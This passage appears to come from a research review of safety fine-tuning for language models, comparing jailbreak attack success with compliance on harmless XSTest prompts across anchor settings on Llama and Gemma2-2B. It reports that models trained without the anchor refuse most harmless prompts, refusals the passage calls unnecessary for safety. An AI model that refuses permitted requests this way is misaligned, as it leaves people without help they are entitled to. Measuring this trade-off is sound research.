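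Nothing in the same table suggests that the anchor helps a model resist attacks. The models without it were by far the hardest to break, because a model that refuses everything is safe by default. After one round with the anchor, ASD had barely become safer, so it may have kept some of its compliance only because it had changed so little. The anchor also did not preserve compliance for long with fixed answers. After three rounds, attacks succeeded on only 2% of requests, but the model answered just 3.6% of the XSTest prompts.

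ASD did better over seven rounds on Llama, ending with attacks succeeding on 8% of requests and the model answering 44% of harmless prompts. But that run used different settings. Half of its anchor prompts were harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, the learning rate was lower, and the teacher had an extra instruction to refuse. Any of these changes could explain the difference.

Coalson and Hong's test is more informative because they varied the weight of the anchor on Gemma2-2B instead of only switching it on or off. They average compliance over XSTest and ordinary instructions.

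| Anchor weight λ | Attack success | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 54.8% | 97.8% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 40.8% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 94.5% |

Adding the anchor raised compliance by 54 percentage points and attack success by less than two, so most of the refusals that appeared without it were unnecessary for safety. The result may overstate the anchor's benefit, because the anchor included 200 XSTest prompts and the test used 50 others from the same collection. It also comes from a single small model, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues found a much worse trade-off with anchors that contained no XSTest prompts.
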